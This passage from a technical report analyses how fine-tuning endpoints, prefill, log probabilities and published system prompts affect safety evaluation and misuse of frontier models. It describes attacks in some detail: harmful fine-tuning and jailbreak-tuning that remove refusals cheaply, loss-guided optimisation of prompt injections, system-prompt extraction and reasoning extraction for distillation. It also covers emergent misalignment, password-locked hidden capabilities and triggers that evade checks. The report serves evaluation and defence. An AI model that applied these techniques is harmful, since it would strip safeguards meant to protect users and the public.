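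This freedom makes results sensitive to the auditor's choices. If one sentence about internet access can cut a rate from 12% to 0.4%, a finding based on a single version of a scenario may reflect the scenario's wording more than the model. Auditors can check for this by running several versions that differ only in details that shouldn't matter. They can also remove a rule to see whether the good behavior depended on it, as OpenAI did with its confirmation policy.

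A real product's system prompt helps auditors avoid artificial scenarios. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, its programming agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write that turn in the production software with its usual system prompt. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. Another model compared Astra's turns with the originals and mistook Astra's for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Such results are more relevant to actual use than results from an invented job, but they apply only to that product and prompt.

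### Secret prompts and published ones

An outsider needs the product's system prompt to imitate this method, and many developers keep their prompts secret. Some prompts contain business information or took a lot of work to write. Users have long tried to get models to reveal them, and Wallace and colleagues included such attempts among the attacks they trained their model to resist. As described earlier, attackers can also infer prompts from token probabilities, or from the text of replies alone.

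An attacker who extracts a system prompt learns which subjects the developer tried to restrict and how the rules are worded. If the same model is available through the API, they can copy the prompt into their own account and practice against a close imitation of the product. The developer would see none of the failed attempts, though the model's provider might. A safeguard that works only while its text is secret is therefore weak, and evaluators should test the product as if the attacker has read the prompt.

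Publishing the prompt gives that knowledge to everyone, including people who want to check the provider's claims. Anthropic describes the claude.ai system prompt as public and used it in its June test of political even-handedness. The test is open source and consists of 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints. Outside researchers can therefore send the same requests to the same model with the same prompt and compare the results. They can also delete the prompt's passage on even-handedness and measure the effect. Developers can adapt the safety instructions that Anthropic tested instead of writing their own.

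An API copy of the claude.ai setup won't be exact. Anthropic ran many of its claude.ai tests with a near-final version of the system prompt, and it updates prompts on a different schedule from its models. The website may also have tools and classifiers that a plain API call lacks. A researcher who gets a different result should first check the dates of both prompts, then whether any of the original replies came from a fallback model.

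## Fine-tuning endpoints: when the customer can change the model itself

If a system prompt doesn't produce the behavior a developer wants, a fine-tuning endpoint may let them train that behavior into a private copy of the model. Companies use fine-tuning to train models to sort documents into their own categories, translate in a particular style, or follow a format they keep getting wrong.

### How the service works

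OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the work from the customer's side, and Microsoft describes the checks that its Azure cloud service adds. Together they give five steps:

1. The customer uploads a file of example conversations, each ending with the reply the model should give.
2. The provider's software screens the file. On Azure, harmful content above a set severity makes the job fail, and the customer learns which categories of harm caused the failure.
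3. The provider trains a copy of the model on its own servers and reports progress to the customer.
4. The provider tests the result. Azure checks the copy for harmful replies before the customer can deploy it.
5. The customer sends requests to the copy as they would to any other model, while the weights stay with the provider.

Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. For one example, the loss is the negative log probability of the reply the customer supplied:

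loss = −Σₜ ln p(token t | the prompt and the reply's earlier tokens)

If the model gives the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 0.693 + 1.609 + 2.303, or about 4.61. The software adjusts the weights slightly to raise these probabilities, then moves to the next batch of examples. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.43. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and an epoch is one pass through the whole file. The arithmetic is the same whatever the reply contains, so training on an example that answers a harmful request makes the model less likely to refuse that request.

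OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a variant in which the customer writes a grader instead of example replies. The grader is a program that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### The evaluated model is no longer the model in use

The features described so far don't change the model's weights. A caller who prefills a reply or writes a hostile system prompt is still using the model that the evaluators tested. A fine-tuning customer uses a model with different weights, and the differences depend on a training file the evaluators never saw. A refusal rate measured on the original model may therefore not hold for the fine-tuned one. One model can have many such variants. Microsoft reports that hundreds of customers have run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models.

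A customer who retrains the model can raise both factors in the prefilling formula, q × r: the chance of a compliant opening and the chance that harmful content follows it. Fine-tuning may therefore undo the remedy for prefilling, which is to train the model to recover from a compliant opening.

Fine-tuning also changes how much work an attack takes. A guided search for a jailbreak can take thousands of queries for each harmful request, but an attacker who has fine-tuned the model once can then make each new request with an ordinary call.

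Safeguards outside the weights can still work after fine-tuning. A classifier that reads the finished reply works on a tuned copy much as it does on the original, and the provider can still monitor the account and close it. These safeguards help only if the provider also applies them to tuned copies, which an evaluator has to check.

### Ten examples and twenty cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues established the problem in October 2023, weeks after OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to its customers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they fine-tuned that model through OpenAI's endpoint and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines. They tested both with 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

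| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals and cost less than $0.20. On Llama, the same attack took five weight updates. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had lost a general habit of refusing rather than just memorizing ten answers. Qi and colleagues inferred that safety training had changed the models only superficially. Qi and others developed this idea a year later in their work on shallow safety alignment.

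The lower half of the table matters more to honest customers. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and training on either one for a single pass made both models less safe. The starting rates differ between rows because each collection came with its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after training. They suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Safety declined more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for others. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to larger declines.

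Their example is a company that fine-tunes a model into a tutor for high school students and trusts the original model's safety record. Nobody attacks the model, but the students get one that refuses fewer requests than the version the provider evaluated.

Adding safety examples to the customer's file lowered the harmfulness rate but did not return it to its original level. With 100 refusals mixed into the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, 500 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did not lower it further.

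These models are old, but entirely benign examples can still weaken a model's safety training, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found when they compared attacks and defences under uniform conditions in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They also found that a defence applied at one stage, such as during training, rarely stops attacks made at another.

### The 2025 study of three providers

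By 2025 the providers had improved their screening enough to stop the attacks from 2023. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a customer could still do with the strongest models each company then let customers tune: five from OpenAI (including GPT-4.1), three Gemini models through Google's Vertex AI cloud service, and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but Vertex AI did not.

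Jailbreak-tuning trains a model to be especially susceptible to one jailbreak prompt, which the attacker then uses with every harmful request. The researchers compared this with plain training on harmful examples and with jailbreak prompts sent to the untuned models. Their main runs used 100 harmful examples and three epochs. They scored the results with StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests with a judge model that checks for refusal and rates how specific and convincing each answer is. Scores run from 0 for a useless reply to 1 for a fully useful one.

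The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more and had the highest score on nearly every model. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples alone reached only about 0.35. Several published prompt-only jailbreaks stayed below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The comparison with prompt-only jailbreaks somewhat overstates fine-tuning's advantage, because the researchers ran each prompt attack once, and at least one of those attacks, Best-of-N, depends on repetition.

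A fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Tuning GPT-4.1, the newest of the OpenAI models, took the team ten minutes of engineering work and less than an hour in total. The tuned models mostly kept their general ability. On 570 multiple-choice questions, three of the four OpenAI models tested did about as well as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse after every kind of fine-tuning. Prompt jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, so an attacker who wants competent help has reason to prefer fine-tuning.

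Murphy and colleagues note that StrongREJECT can't show whether an answer is correct. From this they conclude that if tuning removes refusals from every model, how dangerous a model is depends on its capabilities, so providers should test those.

They advise companies to test capabilities intensively before releasing any model that customers can tune, and to argue formally that the model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. Until someone finds safeguards that survive tuning, they write, releasing such a model also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable and complies with any request. The phrase fits downloadable weights better than hosted copies, because a provider can still read what a hosted copy produces and shut it down. The study's scores don't show how long an attacker could use a hosted copy before the provider did so.

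### How much screening can do

Qi and colleagues found that screening in 2023 was weak even against openly harmful data. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 21 of their 100 harmful answers, and the screening on the endpoint stopped none of them. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when prompted to judge them against the usage policy, so much of that failure was avoidable. Screening has since become stronger, but several teams have still got harmful training past it.

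*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes a better-equipped inspector, an AI agent that audits a fine-tuning job as a whole. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless jobs, it caught 56.2% of the hostile ones. Whether that is good depends on how many customers are hostile. Suppose 100 of 100,000 jobs are. The agent catches 56 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so about 5% of its alarms are real and somebody has to review the rest. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt escapes with probability 0.438, attempts are independent, and the provider fails to connect the accounts, the chance that at least one of four gets through is

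1 − 0.562⁴ ≈ 0.90.

Checks on the fine-tuned model have a different weakness, because they detect only the behavior that the test requests trigger. One model fine-tuned by Qi and colleagues gave harmful answers to 4.2% of their ordinary test requests, close to the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% when the requests included a hidden trigger. A provider that tested it with only the ordinary requests would probably have approved it.

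Even without an attacker, a single test of one fine-tuned copy is weak evidence about safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 checkpoints, made from two base models and two training datasets, and finds that safety scores are inconsistent even when only incidental details change, such as the random seed or the number of epochs. A provider that reports how much harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals should therefore fine-tune several copies and report the spread of results.

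### What the reported loss reveals about the original model

An attacker who uses fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals changes only their own copy. But a fine-tuning endpoint can also leak information about the original model, which endangers people who have never used the endpoint.

The leak comes from the losses in the progress report. The customer can put any text in the training file as the reply, and if the learning rate is almost zero, training barely changes the weights, so the reported loss reveals the original model's log probability for that text. In one respect this is more informative than an API's list of the top 20 tokens, because it covers any text the customer chooses, including unlikely continuations that the list omits.

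Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used this signal in *Fun-tuning* to attack Google's Gemini models, whose fine-tuning service then let customers set the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Their attacker is the third party from the opening section, who plants instructions for somebody else's assistant to read. The attacker uses their own developer account to run a guided search like the one described under log probabilities, keeping changes to the planted text that lower the loss on the desired reply.

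The test set was 40 planted instructions from a public benchmark. As a control, the researchers ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

| Model | Original instruction | Search with random numbers | Search with reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The middle column is the fair comparison because changing the wording at random already helped a good deal. The leak added about 21 percentage points beyond that on each model. The attack was slow, taking 90 tuning jobs and 15 to 60 hours for each planted instruction, but Google charged nothing for tuning, and testing the results cost less than $10 in all.

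Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack in November 2024. In April 2025 Google disallowed very small learning rates and required batches of at least four examples. If four examples have losses of 2, 3, 5 and 6, a customer who sees only the average, 4, can't work out the loss for each one. These limits also constrain honest developers, who use the same settings and loss reports to train well. The researchers also compared other vendors' settings and concluded that some did not rule out the attack.

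A service can withhold log probabilities from its ordinary replies and still reveal them through its training reports, so a statement that log probabilities are disabled needs to cover both.

### Emergent misalignment

Outside researchers have used the same endpoints to learn things about closed models that they couldn't have learned otherwise. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Because GPT-4o's weights are private, outsiders could run the experiment only because OpenAI sold fine-tuning.

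Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and tested eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. After fine-tuning models on each type of answer, they asked 44 unrelated questions and counted the responses that showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a copy of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

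Reinforcement training had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A provider that offers this kind of tuning therefore has to screen the customer's grader as well as the data.

Emergent misalignment is different from a jailbreak. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) stresses that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse. Most of the tests in this section count refusals and could pass such a model, so the provider also needs to ask open-ended questions.

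After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to bring its misalignment score completely back down. Wang and colleagues also looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of separate features. They compared the features before and after tuning and, among the 1,000 most promising candidates, found ten that strongly controlled the behavior. The most important one responds to toxic characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in tuned copies. In some cases its activity rose before the 44 questions revealed any misalignment. A provider could run this check on every tuned copy because it holds the weights, which an outside auditor does not.

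The effect seems to need particular kinds of data. In OpenAI's tests, human-written text caused broad misalignment only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the relevant features in four open models to web pages about villains, domination and similar themes. Training on those pages did not reliably misalign a model, but training on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. A customer who uploads old correspondence probably runs less risk than one who uploads text generated by another model, though neither study tested customers' files.

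*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* later built on this result. Researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. Training another model on those sequences could make that model misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

### Password-locked models: does training reveal hidden abilities?

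Capability evaluators also want to fine-tune models, because refusals, a badly chosen prompt or deliberate underperformance can hide what a model is able to do. Training the model on the task might reveal the ability. Testing whether this works requires models that are known to have hidden abilities, and few of these occur naturally.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning, without using the password. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, finding errors in code, and multiple-choice questions.

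On tasks that required long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one part of a task usually unlocked the others, even when the researchers had locked each part with a different password.

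If fine-tuning on one demonstration makes a model much better at programming, the model must already have had the ability, because one demonstration can't teach a model to program. An attacker might have reached that ability with the right prompt. The evidence that the ability was already there is weaker when fine-tuning used thousands of examples, because the training may have taught the skill. An evaluator whose threat model includes fine-tuning doesn't need to determine whether the model already had the ability, because the attacker gets it either way.

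Poor demonstrations gave worse results however many the researchers used. When trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often much worse than they could with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their own result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test. The problem will grow if models become more capable than the people who write the demonstrations.

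Evaluators without demonstrations can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognize a good answer. In one version, researchers sampled 640 answers per round, trained on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill at programming and error-finding, but much less in mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. If a model is right once in 10,000 tries, a round of 640 answers has about a 6% chance of including a correct one.

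The hidden skill may also have been easier to unlock than a naturally hidden ability would be, because the researchers trained it into the model just before hiding it. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of their training could still be unlocked, but this took two to four times as much data. So if a model still fails after an evaluator tunes it on good demonstrations, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the ability. Failure after reinforcement learning alone is much weaker evidence.

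### OpenAI's worst-case test of its open-weight models

If an attacker can retrain the model, an evaluator can do it first and measure the result. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker with machine learning expertise, good data and millions of dollars for computing, but who can't build such a model from scratch.

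The team worked on the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with the training software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They began by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly 0% and left its general ability intact. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields:

- For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, laboratory knowledge and protocols with deliberate errors to find.
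- For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal, a browser and 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

They compared the results with human experts, other open models, and OpenAI's o3. The comparison with o3 matters because OpenAI had judged that model to be below the High level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

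The trained model scored much higher on biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored 0 because it refused everything, while the trained version beat the expert baseline. An evaluator who tested only the released version would have missed that the model could outperform experts on these questions. The trained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on average across four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization.

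Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. In simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many tries might be practical for someone searching public code in private, but would attract notice on a live system.

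OpenAI says that two findings contributed to its decision to release the weights. Even after the most harmful training OpenAI could devise, the model was roughly at or below the level of o3, and so below High. It was also only slightly ahead of open models that anyone could already download.

The comparison with o3 depends on how well the team trained gpt-oss. They used fairly small data sets and simple tools, and acknowledge that a determined attacker might do better, for instance by training on biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Their evidence is mildly reassuring, because o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology, did no better than expected from its general ability. The team didn't retrain the other open models, so the comparison with them probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, which errs on the side of caution. But a small lead is a poor test if every company uses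 it. The paper warns that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach a dangerous level without any of them failing the test.

A study of this kind also covers hosted fine-tuning, because a model that passes under broader access would also pass under narrower access. This argument works only for models that stay below the threshold after training. By mid-2025, OpenAI was already treating its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The provider of a model like that can't claim that a hostile customer would gain nothing dangerous, so it has to show that screening, classifiers and account checks would stop that customer.

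### What a safety report has to add

When anyone with an account can fine-tune the model, the report should assume that a hostile customer's copy will not refuse requests. Refusal rates for the original model are then little evidence about misuse. The report should include a capability test of a copy without refusals, fine-tuned at least as extensively as the service permits. Testers should also fine-tune their own copies through the public endpoint and use them to attack the remaining safeguards. The report should state which classifiers and monitoring cover fine-tuned copies, how often screening catches malicious fine-tuning jobs designed to evade it, how often it rejects legitimate jobs, and which training measurements the service returns to the customer. For honest customers, it should show how harmless fine-tuning changes the model's refusals and its answers to open-ended questions,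 measured over several runs.

Vetting customers changes who the attacker is likely to be. The report should then state who qualifies, what the provider checks and how many customers have access. It should also consider attacks through a stolen account or by a dishonest employee. The capability test is still necessary because it shows how much harm one mistake in vetting could do. Tests of harmless tuning are still necessary too, because a vetted company may offer its tuned model to members of the public who haven't been vetted.

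If nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model, the report can leave fine-tuning attacks out of its misuse tests, but it should state when this was checked and for which hosts. A model that one provider won't fine-tune may still be open to fine-tuning through another. Microsoft, for example, announced that from April 2026 it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o. Models that customers have already tuned can also remain in use. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service but will keep customers' tuned models running until it retires the underlying models, which for GPT-4.1 means January 14, 2027. Evaluators should still be able to fine-tune the model, because otherwise they may mistake a hidden ability for a missing one.

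## Whether withdrawing a feature makes a model safer

OpenAI's wind-down of fine-tuning is one of many such changes. Since early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each withdrawn features that gave callers control over the companies' models, or launched new models without those features.

| Date | Provider | Change | Reason given in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 launches without partial-turn prefill | None |
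| May 7, 2026 | OpenAI | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start | Newer models need it less |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launch with reasoning that callers can't switch off | None |
| July 2, 2026 | OpenAI | Organizations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lose fine-tuning | Same as in May |
| July 21, 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite reject partial-turn prefill and ignore temperature settings | None |
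| September 1, 2026 | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reject forced tool use | None |
| September 1, 2026 | Anthropic | On Fable 5.1, the API checks that the history before a block of reasoning is unedited, for accounts opened since August 31 | To hinder distillation |
| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra launches without log probabilities or custom temperature | None |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 rejects forced tool use and requests to switch off reasoning | None |
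| January 6, 2027 | OpenAI | The remaining customers can no longer start fine-tuning jobs | Same as in May |

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record most of the Claude changes, and its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* covers that model. OpenAI's *Changelog* covers Astra's launch, and its list of retirements gives the fine-tuning dates. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give the date for the two Gemini models.

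Forced tool use is a setting that makes the model call a program, such as a search tool, instead of replying in text. Distillation means training a rival model on another model's output.

Many of these changes came with a new model, so callers who stay on an older model keep the feature until the provider retires that model. Some of the changes also extend restrictions that applied to earlier models. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* point out that OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked log probabilities since the first one, o1-preview. Other features disappear from models already in use. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that requests for log probabilities worked on two preview models until one day they returned an error.

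### The reasons providers gave

In an email to developers quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI wrote that its newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we’re seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". It didn't mention safety. One customer wondered in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* whether OpenAI wanted to save money, and another suggested in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that it was short of processors.

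Google gave no reason for ending prefill and temperature settings. It tells developers to use system instructions instead, or structured output when they need a fixed format. When J_Kvt asked about the missing log probabilities, the reply on Google's forum was that this was working as intended.

Anthropic's notices don't explain the end of forced tool use either. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, offers the explanation that forcing a tool call made the model skip its reasoning and put its working in the request it sent to the tool.

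Only one of the listed withdrawals, the new check on conversation history, has a stated security reason, and it concerns copying the model rather than harmful requests. The list is therefore poor evidence that providers found the other features dangerous.

### Preserved thinking

Anthropic calls the history check preserved thinking. Callers can't read the encrypted blocks of reasoning they send back with each request, but Anthropic's servers have to decrypt them for the model. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a caller who edited the part of the conversation that came before a block could get Claude to print the reasoning inside. Distillers used this technique on a large scale, often with thousands of fake accounts.

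The API now rejects a request if anything before the block has changed, unless the caller has asked the API to remove the block. Which accounts face this check depends on the model:

| Model | Accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Checked | Not checked |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Checked | Checked |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation abuse there. It also argues that the change matters for safety because a distilled model can gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. This is plausible, but the notice gives no figures for how much distillation the check prevents.

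The check does little against an attacker who wants a harmful answer, because it covers only what comes before a block of reasoning. Anthropic tells developers who mix several companies' models to add another model's reply at the end of the conversation, so that Claude's earlier reasoning stays valid. An attacker can put an invented reply in the same place, or start a conversation that contains no reasoning, so full-turn prefill remains available.

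Auditors can still rewind a conversation and try a different continuation, since that leaves the earlier part unchanged, but they can't rewrite an early message and keep the reasoning that followed it. Sharing transcripts has also become harder. Reasoning from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If a second research team replays the transcript from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning but still returns a response. The team may think it has repeated the experiment, even though the model saw less than it did the first time. The team has to read the part of the response that lists dropped blocks to catch this.

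### What callers can still use

The withdrawals leave a patchwork. This is how the three companies' services stood in early December 2026:

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Only with reasoning off, which Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow | Not public | Not on Gemini 3 models |
| Custom temperature | Only with reasoning off | Rejected by Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, among others | Ignored from Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite onward |
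| Partial-turn prefill | Not offered | Closed from Opus 4.6 onward | Closed from the same two models onward |
| Full-turn prefill | Open | Open | Not covered by the ban, which applies to requests ending in a model turn |
| Fine-tuning | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | Through Amazon's cloud | Open |

Log probabilities have disappeared from OpenAI's strongest models but not from the whole family, because callers can switch reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's migration guide doesn't list logit bias among the settings callers must remove, but an evaluator would have to send a request to find out whether these models accept it. Google's rules apply to all its later models, including Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13.

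OpenAI is closing fine-tuning, but Google is expanding it. In 2026 Google Cloud opened a trial of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash. In September it added a trial of reinforcement fine-tuning in its web console, where customers write the code that scores the model's answers.

Open-weight models keep every feature, and people who don't own processors can rent them. For example, Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists several sizes of Gemma 4.

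### The case for withdrawal

Withdrawing a feature doesn't change a model's weights. A model that would continue a harmful prefill in January will still do so in February if someone restores the feature or steals the weights. What can become safer is the service, and the case that it does depends on four claims:

1. The feature makes the attacker's best attack stronger.
2. Attackers can't get the same effect another way.
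3. The harm averted is greater than the value lost.
4. Privileged access can replace what researchers lose.

The first two determine how far the attacker's best success rate falls. Write V(J, b) for that rate with the feature and V(I, b) for the rate without it, as in the earlier proof. Let o be the share of thwarted attackers who get equally useful help from another model. Then

share of attempts averted = (V(J, b) − V(I, b)) × (1 − o)

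Suppose the best attack succeeds on 80% of requests with the feature and 65% without it. Withdrawing the feature then stops 15 of every 100 attempts. If the attackers behind 10 of those 15 can get the same help from a free open-weight model, withdrawal keeps only the other 5 from getting it.

### How much the best attack weakens

Fine-tuning gave attackers the largest advantage over ordinary prompts in the tests described earlier, and it is hard to replace on the same model. But OpenAI had not offered it on its strongest models. According to a customer in the forum thread on the wind-down, supervised fine-tuning was available only on versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini. Open-weight models that are only months behind today's best closed models can now match GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so o is probably close to 1 for both. Withdrawing fine-tuning may therefore avert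 little harm, even though it removes the strongest attack. Offering fine-tuning on a model like Astra would be far riskier, because an attacker could not get equivalent help elsewhere.

The last stage of OpenAI's timetable is also shorter than it looks, because the company retires GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes one of these models on the last possible day can use it for about a week.

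Partial-turn prefill is the reverse case. Anthropic and Google have removed it from new models, some of them more capable than any model an attacker could download, so o should be lower. It is less clear how much V falls. Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, tested 11 models from four providers by inserting a fake assistant message accepting the request. The API blocked the attempt for three models, and every model that accepted the message was at least partly vulnerable. The highest success rate was 15.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. That is far below the rates on open-weight models in the large test by Struppek and colleagues, who tried many more prefills for each request. Blocking the request at the API stops this attack, but an attacker can switch to another.

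In a forum discussion about whether Anthropic should remove prefill, Pola reported a small experiment that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology after 100 invented exchanges. The model declined only 1.5% of the questions when the exchanges used the API's own user and assistant roles, but declined all of them when the exchanges were plain text with role labels typed in. Pola took this as a reason to remove prefill. However, the invented exchanges were complete turns, which Anthropic still accepts, so the experiment is better evidence that an attacker doesn't need partial-turn prefill. The model is also old, and a newer one might resist the attack.

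Attackers found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had never accepted prefill from the public. Anthropic released both models on June 9, 2026. By June 15, the jailbreak had led the US government to order Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic had disabled both models for all customers (Willison, 2026). Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak, one that didn't work across many kinds of request, and restored access on July 1. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker reported that the team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. The speaker also credited the real progress in resisting jailbreaks more to effort and investment than to smarter models. That favors spending on training and classifiers, which also work against attacks that don't need a withdrawn feature.

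Some of the replacements that providers recommend to honest customers, such as structured output and system prompts, also help attackers. An attacker who can no longer raise the temperature can still vary the wording of each attempt.

Withdrawing features together protects a model better than withdrawing only one. A provider that removes log probabilities but keeps logit bias mostly slows the attack, because logit bias alone can guide a search for a jailbreak.

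Forced tool use and the option to switch off reasoning both let callers make a model act without thinking first. Struppek and colleagues found that GPT-OSS refused far less often when they left its reasoning empty, so removing these options may make refusals more reliable on Claude. But Anthropic's notices include no attack rates with and without the options, and neither do the OpenAI and Google notices for the features those companies withdrew.

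### The value lost

OpenAI reported in an early update on its fine-tuning service that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since the service opened in August 2023. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) describes a fine-tuned programming agent from the startup Cosine that scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, which was then a record. Such gains are less impressive now that ordinary models do much better. Sawers, writing for a company that sells tools for coding agents, quotes consultants who say that most businesses get more from better prompts, tools and checks than from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may still be the better choice for a business with a specialized format or a tight budget.

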